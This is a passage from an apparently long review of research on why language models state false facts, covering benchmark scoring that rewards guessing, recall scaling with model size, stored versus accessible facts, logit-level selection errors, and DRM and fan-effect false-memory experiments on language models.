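- $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so the ratio is small.
- $\delta$ is a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Training on text prediction tends to keep it small.

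A model sorts birthdays it has never seen no better than a coin toss, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half and the error rate is close to 100%. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it estimates how many facts the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

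These results apply to base models and do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the paper, says language models can also avoid hallucinating, because they can abstain when uncertain. It is still unclear why later training doesn't teach them to do so.

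### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs a penalty $L$. The expected score for guessing is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess with a 30% chance | Guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
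| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that could be right scores better on average than "I don't know". A penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$, so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 set the threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

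*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the choice between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

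They also tested reducing hallucination by having a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. This raised GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, but it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

When the question stated how abstaining would count, the four models in this test abstained more as the stakes rose. But at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all of them still scored worse than if they had never answered. Some of their wrong answers must therefore have come from overconfidence rather than a sensible response to the scoring.

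The argument also fits traces less well than answers. A benchmark grades only the final answer, so a model could write "I'm not sure where he was born" halfway through a trace without lowering its score. Grading explains why the model ends with a city, and perhaps why it tries out some candidates first, but not why it states one of them as a fact in the trace, unless a habit of confident answering carries over.

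Models that know equally little can also differ greatly in how often they answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, combined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 concepts that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so a model had nothing to recall. Gemma 3 supplied information about these concepts in 73.3% of its responses, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the six main models, the rate was 33.4% for questions about what a concept meant and 16.2% for questions about whether it existed. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate partly reflects a general tendency to abstain.

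### How recall improves with size and frequency

If models hallucinate because they never learned a fact well, larger models should do better, and so should any model on a topic that its training text covers more fully. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real publication and how relevant it was. For 16 models from four families, the scores followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

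$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The curve gives these values for a very common topic and a very rare one:

| Model size | Topic with 1.2 million works | Topic with 32 works |
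|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation between combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounted for 42.1%, and topic frequency added 17.8%. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

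Models at the bottom of the curve fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. This looks much more like guessing than remembering a related paper. Models higher up the curve often name a real paper but get its year, journal or co-authors wrong, which is harder to describe as a pure guess.

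Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference. A model has to store more concepts than its internal representations have dimensions, so the representations overlap, and a rare concept's signal is too weak to stand out from the others. This resembles the interference in associative-memory networks, but here the noise comes from all the other concepts together rather than from a few close associates.

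The study is observational and covers only references. Smith co-founded the service that graded them, but the other authors checked its accuracy and found that it agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings. The importance of model size does help with a problem that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Publications usually appear in many places, so few should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store publication titles.

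Both results concern how often models are wrong, and neither gives a reason to expect a particular false answer, such as "Chicago" rather than "Boston". The proof about birthdays treats every wrong date as equally likely, and the sigmoid predicts an average score for a topic. In Cheang and colleagues' terms, an arbitrary choice of city would be an unassociated hallucination.

### Facts that the model has stored but does not produce

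A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or can't recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the answer, about 116 words on average. The model either continued the text or answered a question placed after it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the text, two for the club and two for the band, in different wordings. They counted the fact as recalled if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

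In the strongest models, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, very few facts were missing:

| Result for the strongest models | Share of facts |
|---|---|
| Stored | 95–98% |
| Not recalled without reasoning | 26–34% |
| Not recalled even with reasoning | 11–12% |

Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not stored, so it probably helped mainly by giving the models access to stored facts rather than through inference or lucky guessing.

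Storage was seldom the main problem, even for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Models also had more trouble naming the band when given the club than naming the club when given the band, but they did about equally well in both directions when choosing from a list.

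Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after success on all four questions. The Wikipedia text also consists of the kind of related facts that should activate the answer. If a model can name the Boardwalk after a paragraph about Oasis but not after a question alone, spreading activation is a natural explanation. The study therefore shows that many errors are failures of access, but it does not show that association plays no part in them. It also classifies facts rather than wrong answers, so it does not show what the models wrote instead.

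Missing and inaccessible facts may also differ only in degree. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari disease". The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they stopped being able to produce the fact sooner than they stopped being able to confirm it. A half-learned fact can therefore appear stored when a model has to confirm it but missing when the model has to produce it.

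Recognition is not always good evidence either. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. So a model that accepts "Honolulu" might also accept "Chicago".

### How the wrong token wins

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at the moment when a model selects the first token of its answer. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and normally favours the token with the highest one. The selection margin compares the right token $a$ with its strongest rival $b$:

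$$M = z_a - z_b$$

Here $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the two logits. If the margin is negative, the rival wins. Each logit is the sum of two parts, so the margin splits in the same way:

$$M = (\text{base}_a - \text{base}_b) + (\text{item}_a - \text{item}_b)$$

The baseline is the logit that a token would get from the model's average internal state over all the test questions. The item-specific part is what the particular question adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Honolulu" has a baseline of 2 and gains 9 from the question, while "Chicago" has a baseline of 4 and gains 8. The totals are 11 and 12, so Honolulu's margin is −1. The question adds more to Honolulu's logit than to Chicago's, but Chicago's total is still higher because of its higher baseline.

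Ruscio and Thompson gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The baseline was higher for the wrong token than for the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, depending on the model, and tokens that are common in ordinary text tended to have higher baselines. But when the researchers removed the part of the internal state associated with frequency, the right token ranked first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, so the higher baselines of common tokens are not the main obstacle.

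They then tried to repair the failures. They measured how strongly the model's final internal state supported the right token in correct answers, and set the support to that level in the failures. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of cases. A random change of the same size almost never worked. Yet when they let the models continue writing after the repair, the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures.

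The repair changes only one token, and the model still selects each later token as usual. If the right answer is George Orwell, the repair may make the model write "George", but the model could still follow it with "Eliot". The models originally answered only 14% to 28% of the questions correctly, so they may never have learned the answers to many of the others. A successful repair does not show that a model had learned the answer, because the researchers used the right answer to choose which token to strengthen.

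Better evidence of stored answers comes from the models' middle layers. A trained probe ranked the right token above several wrong answers of the same type in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. But these failures were no easier to repair than the others, so information about an answer can be present in the middle layers without bringing the model any closer to writing it.

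The clearest cases are questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. When Ruscio and Thompson copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the later layers of the failed one, the model predicted the right token in 56% to 89% of cases. A state copied from a different question worked in at most 12%. The model must have been able to produce these answers, but whether it did depended on the prompt format. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts.

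These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original, Ruscio and Thompson processed the final internal state twice by mistake, and they have withdrawn its claim that models divide into two types, one with weak answers and the other with strong rivals.

### How far the explanations really compete

Selection and association can describe the same error at different levels. The selection margin measures how far "Chicago" outscored "Honolulu", but not why either got its score. A strong association with the trace could be the reason. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing, for example, models replaced the correct fact with a more common one that shared most of the prompt.

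The equations have the same form. ACT-R's base levels correspond to Ruscio and Thompson's baseline, and its activation from the cues corresponds to their item-specific part.

One of their results counts against a simple account of intrusion. If a strong associate were blocking the right answer, weakening that associate should help. But when the researchers set the rival's support to the level typical of rivals in successful answers, the right token won in only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. In most failures, weak support for the right answer seems to matter more than an unusually strong rival. The test is imperfect because the change could also strengthen a rival whose support was already below the typical level.

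Guesses can also follow associations. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined older models' answers about invented people. A model may answer that someone called Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name sounds Korean. It may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in". The researchers counted an answer as a heuristic if it was stable across several wordings of the question, and as guesswork if it was not. Both differed from exact recall in which parts of the model mattered most.

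In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers that models gave when asked who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They estimated an answer's popularity from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its association with the subject of the question from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT were more popular than the right one, and 20% to 40% were more strongly associated with the subject.

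The wrong birthplaces look like guesses. Only 13% of the wrong cities were distinct, so the model gave the same few cities for many players. These cities were usually more famous than the real birthplaces, and few articles mentioned both the city and the player. For films, however, 79% of the wrong directors were distinct, and the typical wrong director was less famous than the right one. Some of these errors could be intrusions, such as naming a film's producer as its director. But the typical wrong director was also more weakly associated with the film than the right one, so co-occurrence alone cannot explain most of the errors.

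For films and songs, models still gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that were more strongly associated with the subject, even after Ni and colleagues controlled for the popularity of the subject and the answer. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 across six models. For birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. Popularity alone therefore does not explain the models' confidence in their wrong answers, at least on topics where subjects and answers often appear together.

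All these associations involve the question, the name or the kind of answer the question requires. A supporter of the guessing view can accept them and still deny that the text of the trace makes a difference. The two views do conflict on that narrower claim.

### What the guessing and selection view predicts

On this view, false facts should be most common where the true fact is rare and the model is willing to answer. Rarity alone is a weak test because activation theory also predicts more false facts where the truth is rare. A rare fact has a lower base-level activation, and a more common fact can overshadow it. Willingness to answer is a better test. If false facts are guesses, rewarding abstention more should remove many of them without any change to what the model has just read or written.

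Guesses and selection failures should also respond differently to the same remedies. If the model never learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, no rewording of the question should reliably produce that answer, and the wrong answers should vary or settle on a few famous cities. If the fact is stored, a new wording or a list of options should often produce the correct answer, so asking again in a separate prompt is a useful test. A penalty for errors should mainly reduce guesses about facts the model never learned, and should have less effect when the model has stored the fact but confidently selects another answer.

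The strictest prediction is that association with the trace doesn't make a false fact more likely once rarity and willingness to answer are the same. If false facts are only guesses or selection errors that don't depend on the trace, "Chicago" should appear as the birthplace equally often whether or not the preceding sentences have any link to the city. The comparison of equally long traces that would test the activation view would also test this prediction. Equal length matters even more here because longer reasoning might itself change a model's willingness to answer.

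If "Chicago" appeared more often after the sentences about Chicago, a supporter of the selection account could reply that those sentences had raised its logit. That might well be true, but the activation view also predicts it.

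## Do language models show the associative memory errors that people show?

Several groups have given DRM lists to language models, and the results range from no false recognition to rates close to those of people. The results differ largely because the systems store the list differently. A model that can look back at the exact words usually rejects the unlisted word "sleep", while a system that keeps only the general meaning often accepts it. Neither result is good evidence about errors such as "Obama was born in Chicago", because a model recalls such facts from its weights, where it has no list to look back at.

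### Conflicting results on word lists

Researchers usually test language models by putting the lists in the prompt and then asking about one word at a time. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 12 lists to six open models and asked 168 questions, using 30 variations of the prompt. People accept about 70% of the lures from these lists. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B accepted none, and Llama 3.1 70B accepted 1.1%. The smaller Gemma 2 9B accepted 20.2% and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 6.8%, though neither accepted any unrelated words. The researchers concluded that larger models are not susceptible to the illusion, probably because they store the list more reliably than people do. The study left out reasoning models because the human tests measure quick, automatic responses.

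Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, concluded instead that GPT-4.1 shows a weaker form of the human effect. They gave it a list of 120 words from eight DRM lists. It recognised every studied word, even after solving some arithmetic problems, but it also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words. However, there were only eight lures, one per list, so the difference between the two rates amounts to about half a word per test. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure.

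The largest comparison, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found much higher rates. It tested 54 open models from 23 families and compared them with published data from people. The models accepted 45.1% of the lures on average, and people accepted 76.5%. A warning lowered the rate by 5.3 percentage points in models and 4.8 in people. The warning may have led both to check their memories more carefully, or it may have made both less likely to accept any word.

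Two papers from one group report very different results on the same 24 published lists. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. Search systems use them to find passages with similar meanings. The embeddings accepted 58.3% of the lures. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted none.

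| Source | System | Lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | People | 76.5% | 31% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 open models | 45.1% | 29% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| Barman and colleagues | Embeddings | 58.3% | 0% |

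### Why the rates differ

The last column explains part of the conflict. Qwen2 7B accepted almost a third of the lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors had nothing to do with association. The 54 models accepted an average of 45.1% of the lures, but they also accepted about 29% of unrelated words, so the lures' meaning could explain only the difference of 16 points. For people the difference was 46 points.

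Many of the 54 models could hardly do the task, and only 21 accepted studied words reliably more often than unstudied ones. In those 21, the acceptance rate was about 40 points higher for lures than for unrelated words, with an uncertainty range of roughly 28 to 57. This is close to the human figure. The average for all 54 models therefore understates the lure effect in the models that could do the task.

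Studies disagree about whether large models make these errors. In the tests by de Langis and colleagues, models with 27 billion parameters or more made almost none. But the nine models of that size in CogBattery accepted lures about 35 points more often than unrelated words, and in three of them the difference was at least as large as in people. The two studies used different models, lists and instructions, and nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters. One plausible cause is the wording of the question, since a model may be less likely to accept a related word when asked whether the "exact word" was on the list than when asked whether it recognises the word.

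Some models may also have learned the missing words in training. The DRM lists are decades old, and articles about them usually name the missing word, so a model trained on such an article could reject "sleep" without checking the list. Hou and colleagues did not test for this. New lists built from word-association norms would be a fairer test.

The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and the embeddings has a simpler explanation. Barman and colleagues point out that the language model has the literal text of the list in its context, so it can check whether "sleep" is there, whereas the embedding memory can only measure similarity in meaning.

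### Memories that keep only the meaning

An embedding model turns each word into a vector, and words with related meanings get similar vectors. To imitate the DRM task, Barman and colleagues compared each test word's vector with the list's vectors and accepted the word if the similarity was above a threshold. They set the threshold high enough to exclude every unrelated word, but 14 of the 24 lures were still accepted.

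*The Price of Meaning* includes a proof that such errors are hard to avoid. Suppose a memory scores each word $x$ by how far its vector $\phi(x)$ points in some direction $w$ of length 1, and accepts every score above a threshold $\tau$:

$$f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$$

Suppose also that every studied word beats the threshold by at least a margin $m$, and that the lure's vector is within a distance $\delta$ of some weighted average of the studied words' vectors. Then

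$$f(\text{lure}) \geq \tau + m - \delta$$

If $\delta$ is smaller than $m$, the memory must accept the lure. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.80, "bed" scores 0.86 and "nap" scores 0.90. A lure exactly halfway between them scores 0.88, so any threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude "bed". A lure 0.03 away from the halfway point could score as low as 0.85. It would still pass at 0.80, but a threshold of 0.855 would then exclude it and keep "bed".

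The proof fits the experiment less well than it appears to. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures meet the condition that $\delta$ is smaller than $m$. If that were so at the threshold they used, the memory would have accepted all 24, but it accepted only 14. So some studied words must have failed or only just passed at that threshold.

The match with people is also less close than the papers suggest. They compare 58.3% with a human rate of about 55%, which is how often Roediger and McDermott's students recalled the lures. But accepting or rejecting a given word is closer to a recognition test, on which the students accepted 72% to 81% of the lures. The students also accepted some unrelated words, which the threshold was set to prevent. The 58.3% depends on the embedding model. A second memory, which used a different embedding model and stored links between similar items, accepted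 only 5 of the 24 lures. Barman and colleagues note that their embedding model was built for sentences, and that one better suited to single words might give a different rate.

Even so, the embeddings show that similarity alone can make a memory produce DRM errors, without guessing or activation that spreads over time. This supports theories of false memory based on gist or overall similarity at least as well as it supports spreading activation.

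### Taking away the exact record

A better test of this explanation would remove only the exact record of the list from a language model. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) came close in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* by using models with two kinds of memory for their input text.

These hybrid models combine attention with a recurrent state. The attention store holds the keys and values for earlier tokens. It grows with the text and lets the model look up individual words. The recurrent state is a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates after each token. It holds a compressed summary of the text, with no separate entry for each word.

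The researchers had a model read a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and saved the model's two memories of it. They then deleted one memory and asked, "Was the exact word 'sleep' in the list?" The model processed the question normally, so only the deleted memory was missing. Each model saw 100 lists that left out an associated word, as this one leaves out "sleep", 100 lists of unrelated words, and 100 lists that contained the word in question. For the four main models, the researchers repeated this three times.

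With both memories intact, none of the models accepted a single lure. These are the rates after deletion:

| Model | Recurrent state only: lures | Recurrent state only: unrelated words | Attention only: lures | Attention only: unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |
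| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 32% | 11% |

The pattern is clearest in the first three models. With only the recurrent state, they accepted 45% to 89% of the lures but few unrelated words, so they were not just answering yes to everything. With only the attention store, they rejected nearly all the lures. The recurrent state seems to preserve the theme of the list but not which words were on it. Another test supports this, in which the same models had to look up the value under one key in a small dictionary. They never answered correctly from the recurrent state alone but usually did from the attention store.

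The result also makes it less likely that the intact models rejected lures only because they knew how DRM lists work. Anything they had read about these lists was still in their weights after the deletion, yet the models then accepted most of the lures.

The other three models fit less well. With only its attention store, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of lures and 56% of unrelated words, which looks like a general tendency to say yes. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures whichever memory it kept. With the recurrent state alone, it recognised only 48% of the words on the list, so its recurrent memory was poor in general. The researchers tested the two largest models only once.

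Afendulev and colleagues warn that some of the errors could come from the unnatural mismatch created by deleting one memory, since the two normally develop together. To check this, they had each model read two texts, then gave it the attention store from the first and the recurrent state from the second. Each text contained a dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. In at least 99% of cases, the two smallest models gave the value from the first text in the language of the second. Both memories were complete in this test, so a missing memory cannot explain the result. But the researchers did not repeat the test with the DRM lists, so the objection still applies to those results. The models' low rates of accepting unrelated words are some reassurance, since a model that was merely confused would probably have accepted those too.

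Losing the exact record does not always lead to intrusions. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) had 201 adults listen to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, and answer questions about them. They tested 27 language models on the same material. In some conditions, the models could see only short notes they had written while reading. Some passages also described a similar item, to cause interference. People accepted more false statements with interference (14.4%, up from 10.9%). Interference also made the typical model with short notes less accurate, but only because the model missed more true statements, and it did not accept more false ones.

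Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found a similar difference on other memory tasks. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had nearly perfect memories when they could see the whole text. Limiting them to four notes brought their scores closer to people's, but the models made different mistakes. For example, when repeating a series of digits, they often left off the end, which people rarely did.

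The kind of compression probably explains the difference. Notes are incomplete, but the model can still look up the exact text of whatever they contain. The recurrent state mixes the whole list together. Intrusions seem to occur only when a memory blends items, and a memory that only drops some of them produces omissions instead.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Experiments on false combinations of familiar items are a closer comparison for an error like "Obama was born in Chicago" than DRM lists are. The error combines a familiar person, relation and city into a false statement, whereas "sleep" in a DRM experiment is a word that was not on the list but fits its theme.

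People sometimes remember a new item made from parts of two real ones, which psychologists call a memory-conjunction error. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with lists that included words like "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether "sunlight" was there. With both memories intact, the models accepted at most 2% of such words. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32%. It accepted 18% when the list contained only the first part of the word, 5% when it contained only the second, and 10% when it contained neither. If the effects of the two parts added up, the rate with both would have been about 13%. Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B accepted fewer, 17% and 15%, but still well above the 8% and 9% expected from adding the separate effects.

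However, these three models had poor memory in this condition, accepting compounds that were on the list only 27% to 53% of the time. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of the false compounds but also 68% of unrelated words. Qwen3.5-27B accepted about half of the test words when the list contained only one of their parts, and having both parts on the list made no difference. The conjunction effect therefore occurs in some models, but it is weaker and less consistent than the DRM effect.

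Cao and colleagues produced false combinations in their fan experiment without deleting anything. They first repeated Anderson's design with 32 sentences. When each person and place appeared in two sentences instead of one, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5%.

They then invented names for objects and places, so that the model could not rely on anything it had learned in training. Each object and place appeared in 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 of the studied pairs, a number called its fan. The model studied 980 pairs, then judged those and 980 false pairs that recombined the studied objects and places. The researchers ran the experiment five times with new names.

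| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| False pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |

As the fan grew, GPT-4.1 still recognized the true pairs but accepted more false ones. The increase began at a fan of 3, and at the highest fan the model accepted more than half of the false pairs.

For each pair, the researchers also divided the model's probability of answering "old" by its probability of answering "new" and took the logarithm. A positive value means the model favours "old". As the fan rose from 1 to 20, the average rose from about −4.7 to 0 for false pairs and from 6.6 to 8.3 for true pairs.

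The evidence for each true pair became stronger as the fan grew, whereas a simple spreading-activation theory, as in ACT-R, predicts that it should weaken. Cao and colleagues think global matching, which depends on a pair's total similarity to everything in memory, fits the result better.

A small example shows how this works. Let a pair get 1 point for an exact match with a studied pair, and 0.1 for each studied pair that shares only its object or only its place. With a fan of $n$, the scores are:

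$$\text{true pair} = 1 + 0.1 \times 2(n-1), \qquad \text{false pair} = 0.1 \times 2n$$

At a fan of 1, a true pair scores 1.0 and a false pair 0.2. At a fan of 20, they score 4.8 and 4.0. With a fixed threshold such as 0.9, the memory accepts only the true pair at a fan of 1 but accepts both at a fan of 20. This simple version predicts the direction of the change but not the proportions, because it raises both scores equally, while in GPT-4.1 the false pairs gained much more than the true ones. Nobody has yet fitted either theory to the full data.

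Human results are mixed. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, but correct acceptances did not consistently fall. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, false acceptances rose from 3% to 7% and correct acceptances fell from 98% to 90%. GPT-4.1's results are closer to those of the 1983 experiment.

The length of the test had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 answered all 1,960 questions in one growing context, and its rate of false acceptances rose from 12.7% in the first part to 64.9% in the last. This rise does not explain the fan effect, because the researchers mixed the fan levels at random. It does show that a model can misremember a text that is still in its context, since GPT-4.1 had every pair available throughout the test.

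Errors like these can occur without associations of meaning. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested 15 models on the n-back task, in which a model reads a series of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter a certain number of places back. When the correct distance was two, a typical model wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched the one next to the correct position, but only 4% of other wrong letters. The models seemed to track which letters had appeared recently but not their exact positions. GPT-4.1 may similarly recognise both halves of a false pair without checking whether they belonged together.

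### Memory for a text and memory for the world

All these tests of language models measure memory for a text in the context. When a model writes "Obama was born in" in a trace, the context usually has no text that gives his birthplace. The model has to recall it from its weights, which do not contain a list of sentences about Obama that attention could search.

A model's success on DRM lists therefore does not show that its recall of facts is free of intrusions. Qwen2.5-7B rejected every lure, but Barman and colleagues also asked it 14,267 factual questions without any documents. They grouped the questions by how many similar items there were in Wikipedia:

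| Similar items in Wikipedia | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100% |
| 50 to 200 | 25.7% |
| 200 to 500 | 17.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3% |

They interpret this as interference between similar facts in the model's weights. If they are right, the same model can be immune to lures in its context but very prone to interference when it recalls facts about the world.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Such a small model is unlikely to answer every question in a large group correctly, so the first group may be very small. Questions with many similar items may also be harder for other reasons, such as the kind of fact they ask about. The researchers classed 69% of cases as near misses, where the answer was wrong but in the right category, though a guess would usually be in the right category too. They also declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs.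 The experiments on overshadowing, in which common facts displaced rarer ones, are better evidence of interference in the weights because their researchers controlled what the models learned.

Failing a DRM list would not show that a model makes associative errors when it recalls facts, either. A model can accept the unlisted word "sleep" because it tends to say yes, because it misunderstands the question, or because its attention fails in a long context. None of these would affect whether it recalls Honolulu or Chicago as Obama's birthplace. A model whose memory for lists blends related words, like the hybrids with only a recurrent state, may also still have learned the correct birthplace.

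Memory for the context does matter for part of a trace. After writing "maybe Chicago", a model can look back to check whether it wrote "maybe", though not whether Chicago is true. The monitoring view depends on how well models do this, and the fan experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do it well. A long trace may mention Obama, Chicago and his birth many times in different sentences. If a model treats new combinations of familiar parts as old, it could take his birth in Chicago as already established, even if no earlier sentence stated it. GPT-4.1 made this kind of error with invented pairs, but nobody has tested whether models make it with their own reasoning.

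To test a model's memory of the world, researchers have to ask about things it learned in training. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) does this with vocabulary, by having a model pick the right word from four options. One wrong option looks like the right word, another has a definition that shares words with the right one's, and the third is a random word of similar length and frequency. Researchers can then compare how often the model picks a related word with how often it picks the random one, without giving it a list to search. A version for facts could ask where Obama was born and offer Honolulu, Chicago and a similarly famous city with no link to him.

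## Does association predict where a trace goes wrong?

Researchers have rarely measured association itself, so there is little direct evidence on whether false statements appear where the preceding text is strongly associated with them. Studies have instead compared kinds of passage, lengths of trace and what happens after an error. Their results suggest that a false fact often begins as a guess and survives because the model builds on it. The evidence that association determines where the guess appears is much weaker.

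### False statements in digressions

The study that comes closest to comparing parts of a trace by association is *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026), which examined models that reason in writing about images. The researchers asked one model, R1-Onevision-7B, to describe images in detail, divided its traces into segments and labelled each segment "normal" or "divergent" according to its associative strength. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in the divergent segments. These hallucinations were usually objects that were not in the picture. For example, a model describing a beach might reason that people bring umbrellas to beaches and then mention one that isn't there.

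The umbrella looks like an intrusion, but the word "divergent" suggests that these segments are loosely linked, because psychologists generally use "divergent thinking" for thought that ranges over remote ideas. A simple activation account predicts the most errors where a wrong item has strong links to the text, so the result contradicts it if divergent segments are loosely linked. However, Ma and colleagues also call the divergent steps "associative", and they give no scale of associative strength. A segment could also be loosely linked to the picture but strongly linked to the model's previous sentence.

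The errors may also have influenced the labels. GPT-5 made the first set, and three graduate-level annotators checked them. Ma and colleagues do not report hiding the errors from the labellers. A sentence about an umbrella looks more like a digression to a labeller who knows that the picture contains no umbrella. Having labellers read the trace without seeing the picture would prevent this.

Ma and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on labellers. Visual entropy estimates how uncertain the model is about a word's support in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was higher in divergent segments and predicted the labels almost perfectly. They then used it to change what the models wrote, by reducing the probability $p$ of each word $w$ according to its visual entropy $E$:

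$$\hat{p}(w) = p(w)\, e^{-\alpha E(w)}$$

They set $\alpha$, the strength of the change, to 0.75. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "umbrella" has a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.8, while "towel" has a probability of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.1. The adjusted values are 0.27 and 0.37, so "towel" now ranks above "umbrella".

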